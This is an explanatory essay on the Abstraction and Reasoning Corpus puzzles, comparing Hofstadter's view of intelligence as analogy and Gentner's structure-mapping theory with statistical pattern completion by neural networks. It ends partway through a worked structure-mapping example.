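# Analogy-making and deep learning on abstract grid puzzles: relational matching and statistical pattern completion in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus

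## The puzzles and the two explanations of how they are solved

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of visual puzzles meant to test intelligence in people and machines. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published it in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People solve most of these puzzles without practice. Computer programs failed at most of them for about five years, while neural networks were rapidly improving at language and code.

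One explanation was that solving the puzzles takes analogy, which means seeing that two situations share the same relations among their parts, even if the parts look nothing alike. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has long argued that this ability is central to thinking, and his research group wrote programs to imitate it. More recently, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, December 2026) reported that a program built around neural networks scored 87% on the corpus's harder second edition. We cannot tell from the score alone whether such a program makes analogies or produces the same grids in some other way.

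### What a solver sees and has to produce

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) describes each puzzle, or "task", as having a handful of demonstrations, 3.3 on average, and usually a single test input. Each demonstration pairs an input grid with the correct output grid. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, with a median height of 9 and a median width of 10. Each cell holds one of ten symbols, which people see as colours.

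The symbols are stored as the digits 0 to 9. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, the official manual for entrants, notes that the colour assigned to each digit is arbitrary. The digits therefore don't represent quantities, and a rule that depends on their size is mistaken even if it happens to work. The guide illustrates this with a very easy task in which each input is a 2×2 grid with one coloured cell, and each output is the same grid filled with that colour. The demonstrations use colours 1, 4 and 6, while the test input uses colour 8, which the solver has not yet seen in the task.

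The solver builds the output grid, including deciding its height and width, rather than choosing from a set of answers. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Chollet originally allowed three tries per test input, with no feedback except "correct" or "incorrect". The later ARC Prize competitions allow two. A solver's score is the share of tasks it gets exactly right.

A puzzle invented for this report, much smaller than a typical ARC task, shows what this involves. Its grids are one row high, and 0 is the empty background.

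| Invented puzzle | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 3 3 3 0 5 | 5 5 5 0 5 |
| Demonstration | 2 0 7 7 7 7 | 2 0 2 2 2 2 |
| Test | 4 4 0 6 6 6 | ? |

Each input has two bars, each an unbroken run of one colour. The intended rule is that the longer bar takes the colour of the shorter, so the answer is 4 4 0 4 4 4. The demonstrations rule out some simpler rules. The left bar doesn't always copy the right one, because the right bar changes in the second demonstration. Nor does the lower digit always replace the higher, since 5 replaces 3 in the first.

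The demonstrations do not rule out every other rule. "Any bar of three or more cells takes the colour of the other bar" also fits both of them, and it also gives 4 4 0 4 4 4. The two rules would give different answers on an input such as 8 8 8 0 1 1 1 1 1, where the intended rule turns the whole of the longer bar to 8 and leaves the shorter one alone, while the rival rule makes the bars swap colours. Because a solver can get full marks by following another rule, it is useful to speak of an *intended* rule, meaning the rule stated in terms of the concept the puzzle's designer had in mind (here "longer than", which compares two bars, rather than "at least three", which describes one).

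### Why Chollet built it

Chollet objected that AI researchers were measuring skill when they wanted to measure intelligence. A person who plays chess well must have learned the game with abilities that also serve for other things, so we can infer something about that person's mind from their skill. We cannot make the same inference about a chess program, because its engineers may have written the knowledge in or trained it on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. Chollet says developers can "buy" any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or data, and the resulting program need not be good at anything else.

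He therefore defined the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the new situations went beyond that practice. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at tasks that neither could have known about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Chollet also gave a formal version using algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. He presented the definition as one that researchers could act on, not as the one true account of intelligence.

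The formal version distinguishes the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces for a particular task. In the bar puzzle, the skill program would be a routine that recolours the longer bar. Anyone could write that routine in a few lines, and running it takes no intelligence. Chollet wanted to measure the step from two demonstrations to the routine.

Most of ARC's design follows from this. Each task has only a few demonstrations, so a solver can't learn the rule from thousands of cases. Every task has its own rule, and the tasks used for scoring should be new to both the solver and its developers. Of the original 1,000 tasks, Chollet published 800, half for training and half for evaluation, and held back 200.

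The remaining requirement is that solvers should need no prior knowledge beyond core knowledge, a notion from developmental psychology. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues, who proposed that human cognition rests on four early systems for understanding objects, agents and their goals, number, and the geometry of space. In ARC, knowledge of objects means seeing cells that touch or share a colour as one thing, which persists when noise or another object covers part of it. Number means counting, comparing and sorting, with quantities up to about ten. Geometry includes symmetry, rotation, and inside and outside. Goals fit ARC less well, because a pair of grids does not show time passing. Chollet thought that some pairs look like the start and end of a purposeful process, such as a line finding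 its way round obstacles, and that seeing them this way probably helps but is not strictly necessary.

The puzzles may not rely on language or on learned symbols such as arrows. The bar puzzle meets this standard. Solving it takes the idea of an object, to see 7 7 7 7 as one bar, and the idea of number, to see that one bar is longer. Chollet acknowledged that psychologists have not settled exactly what infants start with, so the list is only a reasonable working assumption.

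### Neural networks, language models and reasoning models

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the cells of a grid, and passes them through layers of multiplication by weights and addition, with a simple non-linear step between layers, to produce an answer. Training compares this answer with the right one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Nobody writes rules into the network, and this has two drawbacks that Mitchell described in a review of the field. Such systems need large training sets, and they are prone to learn statistical shortcuts, which are features that go along with the right answer in the training data but aren't the concept that people meant.

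A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, where a piece may be a word, part of a word or a digit. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece. To write, the software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A language model can attempt ARC puzzles in the same way, without special machinery. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that nearly all evaluations give the model the grids as tables of digits. The model then continues the text with the digits of the output grid.

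A reasoning model is a language model with further training, much of it on problems whose answers a computer can check, that leads it to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. On the bar puzzle such a chain might propose that the left bar copies the right, try this on the second demonstration, drop it and propose something else. The chain is still text, produced piece by piece in the way just described. It makes a great difference all the same. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, dates the first real success of language models on ARC to the arrival of reasoning models, and reports that plain language models still did poorly on the original puzzles in March 2026. (Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now maintains the puzzles and runs the competitions.)

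### Two explanations of a correct answer

Suppose a program returns 4 4 0 4 4 4. How did it get there?

*Relational matching:* the solver lined up the parts of the situations according to the relations they stand in, whatever the parts look like.

*Statistical pattern completion:* the solver produced the continuation that regularities in earlier data made most likely.

On the first account, the bars of 3s, 7s and 6s correspond because each is the longer of its pair. Their differences in colour, length or position don't matter. Once the 6s are identified as the longer bar, the answer follows. On the second account, the network was trained on many rows of digits, some perhaps from puzzles about recolouring bars, and its weights made 4 4 0 4 4 4 the most likely continuation. A usable definition of statistical pattern completion has to specify what counts as earlier data and what counts as a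 regularity. Both accounts may be true, since statistical training could in principle give a network weights that carry out the matching.

Mitchell called ARC a collection of "visual analogy" tasks, and for years it was natural to assume that a program would have to make analogies to solve them. The ARC Prize Foundation gives the usual argument for this, which is that each task has too few examples for statistical pattern-matching to work. But as the foundation also explains, this limits only what a solver can learn from the task itself, not what it can practise beforehand. A developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, repeating this until there are millions of puzzles and any new one closely resembles an old one. Chollet had tried to choose tasks that would not lend themselves to this, but the foundation now believes it has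 happened with the first two editions of ARC, whether or not anyone intended it. Pattern completion therefore seems to be a serious candidate explanation, though this doesn't show that any particular answer was produced that way.

### Three editions

The 2019 corpus is now called ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same grids, ten colours and requirement for an exact output, but harder rules. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe tasks in which several rules interact. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects, and fit each one into the hole of its own shape. People who attempted the new tasks took 2.7 minutes on average, whereas many of the old ones had needed hardly any thought. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games on a 64×64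 grid with 16 colours, and the player gets no instructions or stated goal. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are also new to the game. Because there are no demonstrations to align with a test input, results on ARC-AGI-3 bear less directly on the choice between the two explanations.

### How well people do

The usual human baseline for ARC-AGI-1 is 64%, the average score on the public evaluation set reported in *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2025). The study recruited more than 1,700 people through the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk and covered all 800 public tasks. Each person solved a practice task, then got five random tasks from either the training or the evaluation set, with three attempts at each and no time limit. About ten people tried each evaluation task. Participants received $10, plus a $1 bonus if they had solved one randomly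 chosen task and described their solution adequately.

The average was 76.2% on the training tasks and 64.2% on the evaluation tasks. The second figure is uncertain because about a quarter of the people in the evaluation group left before finishing. LeGris and colleagues estimated that it would be between 55.9%, if all the missing answers were wrong, and 68.9%, if they were all right. A third of the evaluation group solved every task they tried, and a sixth solved none. Of the 800 tasks, 790 were solved by at least one person.

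Other studies report higher scores, which differences in tasks and participants help explain. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026) reports about 90% for 40 people under supervision and about 80% for 220 online. It used 75 tasks from the easier training set, all with outputs the same size as the inputs, and its online analysis excluded anyone who solved ten or fewer. The 97% and 98% that Chollet and colleagues cite for the private tasks are the scores of two individuals.

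Even the 64% needs adjusting before it can be compared with machine scores. That figure is based on three attempts, but ARC Prize counts only two, and the human average on two attempts is 60.2%. Machine scores also usually come from the hidden tasks, which Chollet and colleagues say are generally harder than the public evaluation set. So a program that solves 64% of the hidden tasks in two attempts has probably done somewhat better than the average crowd-worker.

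## The claim that intelligence is the perception of shared relations

We can't tell from people's ARC scores how they solve the puzzles, but Hofstadter's general account of thinking would cover this. He holds that a person makes sense of anything new by seeing that it is like something familiar, and that the likeness lies in how the parts are related rather than in how they look. He and his research group built computer models based on this idea and described them in *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* (1995). He defended the idea at greatest length in *Surfaces and Essences* (2013), written with the psychologist Emmanuel Sander. His most compact statement of it is the 2001 essay "Analogy as the Core of Cognition", which Stanford University reprinted in *Presidential Lectures*. He complains there that psychologists treat analogy as one special variety of reasoning, when in his view it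 is "everything, or very nearly so".

### How the argument runs

Hofstadter starts from the idea that thinking about a situation means applying concepts to it. Suppose you read a newspaper report about one group violently driving another out of a region, and the phrase "ethnic cleansing" comes to mind, although the article never uses it. It would also come to mind if you heard the article read aloud or read it in Braille. Hofstadter calls this "high-level perception" because it resembles seeing but doesn't depend on any particular sense. A person who looks at the row 2 0 7 7 7 7 and thinks "two bars, one longer" is using the same kind of perception.

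Hofstadter then argues that a concept applies to a new case because the case is like earlier ones. No two cases are identical, so the mind has to match the new one inexactly to what it already holds, and he calls this matching analogy. His slogan "a concept is a package of analogies" means that a concept is the accumulated set of likenesses that led someone to group certain things together, and each new use can add another. His example is "shadow", which starts as the word for the dark patch behind something that blocks the light. Geographers call the dry land beyond a mountain range its "rain shadow", and one could call the green circle under a tree after a snowfall a "snow shadow". A young swimmer whose mother competed in the Olympics may live in her mother's shadow. Hofstadter also suggests that a war casts a shadow in the form of births that never happen in later generations.

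The likeness in these cases is relational. A green circle on a white lawn is like a shadow, though it isn't dark, because in both cases an obstacle stopped something that was travelling and kept it from reaching the area beyond. Mitchell makes the same point with "bridge". Ants, a loan, and a leg stretched from the couch to the coffee table can all serve as bridges. They have almost nothing in common except that each joins two sides across a gap.

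Hofstadter also gives an example from his own memory of an analogy that no word names. He once waited at the end of a long pier in a Danish fishing village, hoping that a friend who was due that day would spot him there, rather than running into him in the streets. About fifteen years later, he was trying to rearrange the letters of the surname Kolodner into an English word. Ordinary arrangements had failed, so he hoped to find a word beginning with "kn", where the "k" is silent. Just as he realised that this clever idea probably wouldn't work either, he remembered the pier. The streets correspond to the ordinary arrangements and the pier to the "kn" words, and both situations involve a fading hope.

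The last step of the argument is that the same process underlies everything from choosing a word to scientific discovery. Hofstadter describes meeting acquaintances in the corridor of an Italian institute, with a second or two to choose between "buon giorno", "salve", "ciao" and other greetings, each suited to a different degree of familiarity. Slips of the tongue suggest that several candidates compete before one is spoken, as when a speaker who could say "mop" or "broom" says "brop". Among scientific ideas, Mitchell cites Darwin's comparison of competition in nature with competition in an economy, and John von Neumann's comparison of the computer with the brain.

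Hofstadter proposes a "central cognitive loop" to explain how single analogies become a train of thought. The mind fetches a chunk of long-term memory, such as the afternoon on the pier, and puts it in short-term memory. There it unpacks some of the contents and perceives them in light of whatever else is active. This reminds it of something else, which it fetches in turn. He thinks most thought wanders in this way and that problem-solving is peripheral. This makes ARC a slightly odd test of his view, because ARC tasks are problem-solving. He would regard seeing a run of cells as "the longer one" as the central part of the task.

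### How much the thesis covers

Hofstadter's evidence consists of examples, many from ordinary speech. They make a good case that people draw analogies constantly and without noticing, but they can't show that people do little else, because he chose examples that contain analogies.

The main difficulty is how broadly he defines analogy. He applies the word whenever something new triggers a mental category, such as when someone tastes a dish and thinks "okra curry". The taster matches a new sensation to remembered ones, but does not seem to align any parts by their relations. If this is analogy, then so is an image classifier's labelling a photograph "duck", since the classifier also matches a new input inexactly to a category formed from old ones. Almost anything that learns would qualify, and "intelligence is analogy" would no longer distinguish relational matching from statistical pattern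 completion. We can restore the distinction by keeping the word for likeness in relations, as in the snow shadow, but then much everyday categorising is not analogy, and we can no longer say that analogy is nearly everything.

Hofstadter's account of the mechanism is more definite, because it rules out some mechanisms for thinking, though it does not rule out any kind of thought. He anticipates the complaint that he has only revived associationism, the old doctrine that one idea calls up another. He replies that his loop needs more than a link between ideas, because the mind has to move a chunk into short-term memory, open it and inspect what is inside. He also rejects a view he attributes to connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple units. On that view, thinking is just many concepts in long-term memory becoming active at once, with no separate area in which the mind builds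 temporary structures.

In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that any two things are alike in countless respects, so calling them alike explains very little until we say which respects matter. The green circle under the tree is like a shadow, but it is also like a putting green. Hofstadter would answer that recently active concepts and a person's favourite themes make some likenesses easier to notice than others. That seems right, but much of the explanation then depends on how those concepts and themes have this effect.

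Psychologists also don't agree that concepts rest on analogies. Mitchell lists several rival theories, on which a concept is a typical example, a small theory of the world, a simulated perception, or something like a short probabilistic program. "Longer than" fits the program theory rather well, because a person applies it by comparing two lengths, which doesn't seem to require remembering earlier pairs. Hofstadter could answer that the person already needed analogy to see the cells as bars and to pick out length as the thing to compare. This is a fair reply, but it implies that analogy prepares the comparison and some other process makes it.

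### Deduction, causes and search

A similar division of labour appears in other kinds of thinking. In the bar puzzle, for example, the second demonstration refutes the guess that the left bar is always a copy of the right one. Past experience may have prompted both the guess and the check. But the conclusion follows because one exception disproves a rule that is supposed to hold in every case, whether or not the exception reminds anyone of anything. Software can check such steps by applying fixed rules. Hofstadter might say, perhaps rightly, that the software isn't thinking, but people do sometimes follow a deduction to a conclusion they find strange.

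Analogy is good at suggesting possible causes but bad at choosing among them. A farmer who notices that the cock always crows before sunrise may wonder whether the crowing causes the sunrise. The farmer can find out by keeping the cock quiet one morning and seeing whether the sun still rises.

Chess shows that analogy and search can lead to the same skill. Hofstadter points out that experienced players group the pieces at a glance into meaningful clusters and so find good moves almost at once. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied mainly on examining enormous numbers of possible continuations. Chollet would deny that this was intelligence because the machine could do nothing else. But that objection concerns the narrowness of the skill, and would apply equally to a program that played chess by analogy and could do nothing else.

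A substantial part of the thesis survives. People facing something new have to decide what sort of thing it is before they can usefully deduce, experiment or search, and they often decide by seeing relations it shares with something they know. Hofstadter concedes that his view may be "overly ambitious", and remarks that good ideas are often stated too broadly at first.

### Relational thought in other animals

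If relational thinking sets human intelligence apart, other animals should be worse at it. In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that other animals are worse at it, and that the difference is one of kind. They accept that animals notice likenesses and can learn about relations they perceive directly, such as one object being larger than another, but deny that any nonhuman species reasons about relations between relations, or about the role a thing plays apart from how it looks. They find this gap in nearly every area they review, and they don't think language or culture alone can explain it.

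Much of the dispute concerns a test called relational match-to-sample. The animal sees a pair of identical shapes, AA, and has to choose between another identical pair, BB, and a mixed pair, CD. None of the shapes in BB occurs in the sample, so the animal apparently has to match the relation "same". Penn and colleagues replied that it could instead respond to how varied each display looks. A standard measure of variety is entropy,

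H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the items that are of kind i. AA and BB each have an entropy of 0 bits, and CD has 1 bit. An animal that simply picks the display whose variety is closest to the sample's will always be right, without any idea of sameness.

There was evidence that some animals judge how varied a set of pictures is. Joël Fagot, Edward Wasserman and Michael Young (2001) trained baboons on arrays of 16 pictures, for which the entropy is 0 bits if the pictures are all alike and 4 bits if they are all different. The baboons did worse with fewer pictures. This result fits judging variety better than grasping "same" and "different", because those concepts apply to two pictures as well as to sixteen, whereas the difference in entropy between all-alike and all-different arrays shrinks as the arrays get smaller.

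*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article together with replies from other researchers. The psychologists Dedre Gentner (whose theory of analogy is about aligning relations) and Stella Christie agreed that humans far exceed other species in relational ability, but argued that this ability depends on a symbol system such as language. The linguist Derek Bickerton likewise argued that words were decisive. Louis Herman and colleagues disputed the gap between humans and other species, citing their work with bottlenose dolphins.

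Later experiments have made an absolute gap harder to defend. Fagot and Roger Thompson (2011) gave 29 baboons the test with pairs instead of large arrays, and six learned it after thousands of trials. Anna Smirnova and colleagues (2015) reported that two hooded crows passed it without training on relational matching, after practising only with items that were alike. The entropy explanation is still possible in principle, since AA and CD also differ in variety, but it would have to account for how readily the crows transferred from one task to the other.

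None of this supports the claim that intelligence simply is analogy. If Penn and colleagues are right, apes and crows manage much intelligent behaviour without matching relations between relations, so such matching is at most what distinguishes human intelligence. If analogy covers all categorising, as Hofstadter argues, these animals make analogies constantly, and analogy doesn't help explain how people differ from them.

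### A claim about intelligence and a claim about engineering

"Intelligence consists in making analogies" is a claim about what intelligence is, while "an intelligent machine needs a program built for making analogies" is a claim about how to produce it. The two are easy to confuse, but the second follows from the first only if we also assume that no system will match relations unless its designers program it to.

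The human brain gives us some reason to doubt this premise, because it comes to make analogies without anyone spelling out the procedure. Hofstadter himself says that babies start with a few crude categories and build up the rest over a lifetime. If Gentner and Christie are right about language, much of this ability depends on learning a set of symbols from other people. Evolution may have supplied machinery that makes such learning possible, so we can't conclude that any network with enough data will do the same.

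Training a neural network could in principle have a similar result. Suppose a network trains on thousands of puzzles in which the colours, positions and sizes vary but the relations stay the same. Weights that match parts by their relations would then reduce the errors, and training might produce them, or it might produce shortcuts that do nearly as well. Hofstadter's argument doesn't establish which will happen, because it is about what minds do and not about what training produces.

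Something similar has happened with self-reference, another of Hofstadter's themes. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, recalls that many readers of Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) came away believing that the secret of intelligence, and so of AI, would have a lot to do with self-reference. Yet today's models can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem better than most people, without anyone having had to build self-reference into them. The parallel is only suggestive. A system can talk about analogies without solving puzzles by making them, just as it can talk about itself without having the kind of self Hofstadter was writing about.

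A better argument for the engineering claim uses Hofstadter's mechanism. If thought needs a temporary working area and a neural network has none, someone will have to add one. Penn and colleagues tended toward this view, since they looked for an explanation of human thought in networks designed specially to handle symbols. But a reasoning model has a working area of a sort in the intermediate steps it writes. Developers didn't design that text for making analogies, though a model could use it to describe two situations and compare their parts.

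Mitchell's position in 2021 was more cautious than the engineering claim. She wrote that no AI system was close to forming humanlike abstractions or analogies, and that the field should study the subject more. She did not say that only a purpose-built analogy program could succeed, and she included deep learning among the approaches she reviewed. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* introduced her as explaining why AI doesn't "think" or "reason" like humans. Someone who holds that view can still expect networks to keep improving at the puzzles.

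A high ARC score from a neural network therefore counts against the engineering claim only if solving the puzzles requires analogy, because the network must then have learned to make analogies. If the puzzles can be solved without analogy, the score is weak evidence about either claim.

### What Hofstadter has said about language models

Hofstadter used to be dismissive of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In a 2022 essay for *The Economist*, he wrote that there were no concepts behind its answers.

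By 2023 Hofstadter had changed his mind. In the podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*, he told Kim that people who call chatbots' output inherently meaningless are mistaken. In the 1960s he had written a program that strung random words together into grammatical sentences, and he decided that the words meant nothing because they didn't correspond to anything in the world. He thinks we come to accept that a system's words have meaning when they match events consistently over a long time, and he saw chatbots' words increasingly doing so. Chatbots still made absurd mistakes, such as ChatGPT's "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which fails at n = 1. But he reasoned that if there was meaning, there were ideas, and if there were ideas, there was thinking and with it some degree of consciousness.

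He described the experience as traumatic and said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had expected machines to need hundreds of years to get anywhere near the human mind, and he had never imagined that anything deep could come out of a feed-forward network, in which signals travel in one direction only. (A language model is feed-forward only while it computes a single token.) Both beliefs are about what it takes to build a mind. He did not tell Kim that he had been wrong about analogy, so his change of view bears on the engineering claim and leaves the claim about intelligence largely unchanged.

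In July 2023, after a reader sent him a text that GPT-4 had written in his voice, Hofstadter wrote an essay for *The Atlantic* calling such models "repellent and threatening to humanity" (*Hofstadter on LLMs*, 2023). One reason was that they were flooding the world with fakery. Another was that people would mistake systems with no experience of anything outside text for reliable authorities on the world (The Decoder, *"Gödel, Escher, Bach" author Douglas Hofstadter fears AI*, 2023). He was still afraid when Horgan (2025) interviewed him by email for *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*. He compared humanity to a driver who speeds up as the fog gets thicker, and thought it "very possible" that an explosion of machine intelligence was coming.

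In a letter from about the same time, Hofstadter sounds more like his old self. Marcus published the letter, with Hofstadter's permission, in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*. A reader had sent Hofstadter conversations in which language models seemed to reveal they were conscious, and he had received dozens like them. He found nothing in them that resembled genuine thinking, only words "being thrown about in a glib fashion". He blamed the Eliza effect, the tendency to read understanding into a computer's text, named after a simple 1960s chatbot.

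This is hard to reconcile with what he told Kim, unless he was judging only those particular conversations and not language models as a whole. His explanation of the conversations describes statistical pattern completion. He wrote that the models had absorbed thousands of science-fiction stories about conscious robots and were recombining phrases from them. That is plausible for talk about robot consciousness, which is plentiful in the training text. Whether it could also explain a correct answer to an unfamiliar ARC task depends on how closely the network's earlier puzzles resembled the new one.

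## Structure-mapping: analogy as the alignment of relations

Goodman objected that any two things are alike in countless respects. Answering him requires a rule about which respects matter, and Gentner (1983) proposed one for analogy in *Structure-Mapping*. She argued that an analogy carries over relations from one situation to another but not the appearance of things, and that people prefer connected relations to isolated ones. Her rule depends only on the form of a description, so a program can apply it without information about atoms, water or coloured bars.

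### What a description contains

Gentner starts with a written description of each situation. It names *objects*, such as the sun and a planet. An *attribute* is a property of one object, as in yellow(sun). A *relation* involves two or more things. A *first-order relation* involves only objects, as in revolves-around(planet, sun). A *higher-order relation* involves at least one other relation, as in cause[attracts(sun, planet), revolves-around(planet, sun)], which means that the planet revolves around the sun because the sun attracts it.

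In an analogy, the familiar situation is the *base* and the one we want to understand is the *target*. When someone says that the atom is like the solar system, the sun corresponds to the nucleus and the planet to the electron. Replacing the names turns revolves-around(planet, sun) into revolves-around(electron, nucleus). The mapping leaves out attributes, such as the sun's yellow color, so the analogy doesn't imply that the nucleus is yellow.

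A mapping has to meet two conditions. *One-to-one correspondence* means that each item in the base has at most one partner in the target, and the other way round. *Parallel connectivity* means that if two relations correspond, the things they relate must correspond too, in the same order. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, express this as

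Map(R(x₁, x₂)) = R′(y₁, y₂) ⇒ Map(x₁) = y₁ ∧ Map(x₂) = y₂.

If the two "revolves-around" relations correspond, then, the planet has to go with the electron, because each is the thing that revolves.

These conditions still allow relations that people don't carry over. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planet, but people carry only the mass relation over to the atom. Gentner's explanation is that mass belongs to a connected system. The gravitational force is F = Gm₁m₂/R², so the masses, the distance and the attraction constrain one another, and together they determine what revolves around what. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around it. The electrical attraction in an atom follows a law of the same form, with charges in place of masses. Temperature has no role in either system. *Systematicity* is the preference for relations that higher-order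 relations connect into a system like this.

Gentner thought that defining analogy as a search for causes would limit it too much, so she proposed a preference for nested relations instead. She noted that causal knowledge is usually more deeply nested than a list of facts, so this preference tends to favour causes even though it isn't defined in terms of them. But the outcome then depends on how someone chose to write the description.

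### Analogy, literal similarity and mere appearance

The same vocabulary separates analogy from other ways of being alike.

| Kind of comparison | Shared attributes | Shared relations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | Many | Many | Another star system is like ours |
| Analogy | Few | Many | The atom is like the solar system |
| Mere appearance | Many | Few | A sunflower looks like the sun |
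| Anomaly | Few | Few | Coffee is like the solar system |

The boundaries are gradual, because two situations that share relations become more literally similar as their objects look more alike. Gentner also describes *abstraction*, in which the base contains general placeholders instead of particular objects, as in "the atom is a central force system".

The number of shared features doesn't determine how good an analogy is. Gentner points out that 3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4, and equally as 200 is to 400, even though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. She also had people write interpretations of comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb". The interpretations mostly described relations, and the analogies people rated most apt were those for which they had written the most relational information.

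Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, recounts experiments in which people often failed to recall a relevant case stored in their memory, and tended to recall cases that shared surface features. Researchers later disputed these conclusions. If the conclusions are right, Hofstadter's sudden memory of the Danish pier is less typical of thought than he suggests. ARC solvers largely avoid this problem because the demonstrations are in front of them.

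### How the Structure-Mapping Engine works

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, implemented the theory as a program, usually called SME. SME is an analogy engine in the strict sense, since its main operation is to build a correspondence between two structured descriptions. Their example compares water flowing through a pipe from a beaker to a vial with heat flowing along a bar from hot coffee to an ice cube.

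The water description includes the statement

cause[greater(pressure(beaker), pressure(vial)), flow(beaker, vial, water, pipe)].

It also records that the beaker is wider than the vial, and that water is a liquid with a flat top. The heat description records that the coffee is hotter than the ice cube, that heat flows from the coffee to the ice cube, and that coffee is a liquid with a flat top. It contains no statement about what causes the flow. Pressure, diameter and temperature are *functions*, which take an object and return a quantity.

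**Local matches.** SME begins by pairing statements that use the same relation, and then pairs the things inside them. It treats each pair as a *match hypothesis*, a guess about one part of the comparison. "Greater" can pair only with "greater", but different functions can pair, so pressure and diameter can each pair with temperature. The example produces 14 hypotheses, some of which conflict. For instance, coffee pairs with the beaker as the source of the flow, and with water because both are liquids.

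Gentner required matched relations to be identical because, if they only had to be similar, the theory would have to explain that similarity, then the similarity between their components, and so on without end.

**Consistency checks.** For every hypothesis H, SME works out Emaps(H), the pairs of objects on which H depends, and NoGood(H), the hypotheses that can never appear in a mapping with H. It rejects H as self-contradictory if

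Emaps(H) ∩ NoGood(H) ≠ ∅.

It also removes any hypothesis that pairs two relations whose arguments can't be paired.

In the **merging** step, SME groups each consistent hypothesis at the top of a structure with everything beneath it, then combines these groups until any further addition would cause a contradiction. Each result is a *global mapping*, and this example has three. The first matches pressure with temperature and water flow with heat flow, the second matches diameter with temperature, and the third matches water with coffee because they share attributes.

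In the pressure mapping, both parts of the "cause" statement have counterparts in the heat description, but the statement itself does not. SME copies the statement across with the names replaced, producing the candidate inference that heat flows because the coffee is hotter than the ice cube. Candidate inferences are only conjectures, and SME leaves testing them to other programs. If an object in the base has no counterpart, SME adds to the target a hypothetical object that is "something like" it. Physicists once made this kind of inference when they compared heat with water and proposed a heat substance, caloric.

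**Structural scoring.** SME gives each hypothesis a weight, and each matched statement passes 80% of its weight to the pairs directly beneath it. The pairing of the pipe with the bar gets 0.63, all of it from the flow match. The pairing of the beaker with the coffee also gets support from the matches involving pressure and diameter, and SME combines the three contributions:

1 − (1 − 0.57)(1 − 0.57)(1 − 0.63) ≈ 0.93.

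Pairs under a lot of shared structure therefore score highly, which is how SME implements systematicity. The weights add up to about 6 for the pressure mapping, 3.9 for the diameter mapping and 2.4 for the attribute-based mapping.

Most of these steps take time that grows at worst with N², where N measures the size of the descriptions. Merging can take time proportional to N!, the number of ways to pair N objects with N others, when a description is a flat list of similar facts, such as an ARC grid described only as separate cells. With ten cells in each grid, there are 3,628,800 possible pairings. Descriptions with varied, deeply nested relations allow far fewer pairings.

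*Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) describes a faster method that replaced the exhaustive merge. It starts with the highest-scoring group of matches, then repeatedly adds the next-best compatible group. This "greedy" method takes time proportional to n² log n at worst, but it can miss the best mapping because it never removes a group it has added. In a test on 56 analogies, it found the same best mapping as the exhaustive method in 52. It has sometimes had trouble with large descriptions of diagrams.

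The order of the steps also led to two predictions about how quickly people compare pictures. When two pictures have little in common, SME finds few local matches and can stop early, so people should be quick to answer "different". Naming a particular difference requires a finished alignment, which is easier to reach when the pictures are similar, so people should name differences faster for similar pairs. Forbus and colleagues report that experiments found both effects. These effects are better evidence that people align structures than a correct answer to an analogy problem is, because a program could reach that answer in many ways.

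### The bar puzzle as a structure-mapping problem

In the invented puzzle from the first section, the first demonstration is 3 3 3 0 5 → 5 5 5 0 5 and the second is 2 0 7 7 7 7 → 2 0 2 2 2 2. Let bar3 stand for the bar of 3s, bar5 for the single 5, and so on. The function colour-of returns a bar's colour, so colour-of(bar5) = 5. Let takes-colour-of(x, y) mean that the colour of x in the output equals the colour of y in the input.

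Suppose we also write down two possible reasons for each change of colour, one based on length and one on position.

| | Demonstration 1 | Demonstration 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | longer-than(bar3, bar5) | longer-than(bar7, bar2) |
| Position | left-of(bar3, bar5) | left-of(bar2, bar7) |
| Change | takes-colour-of(bar3, bar5) | takes-colour-of(bar7, bar2) |
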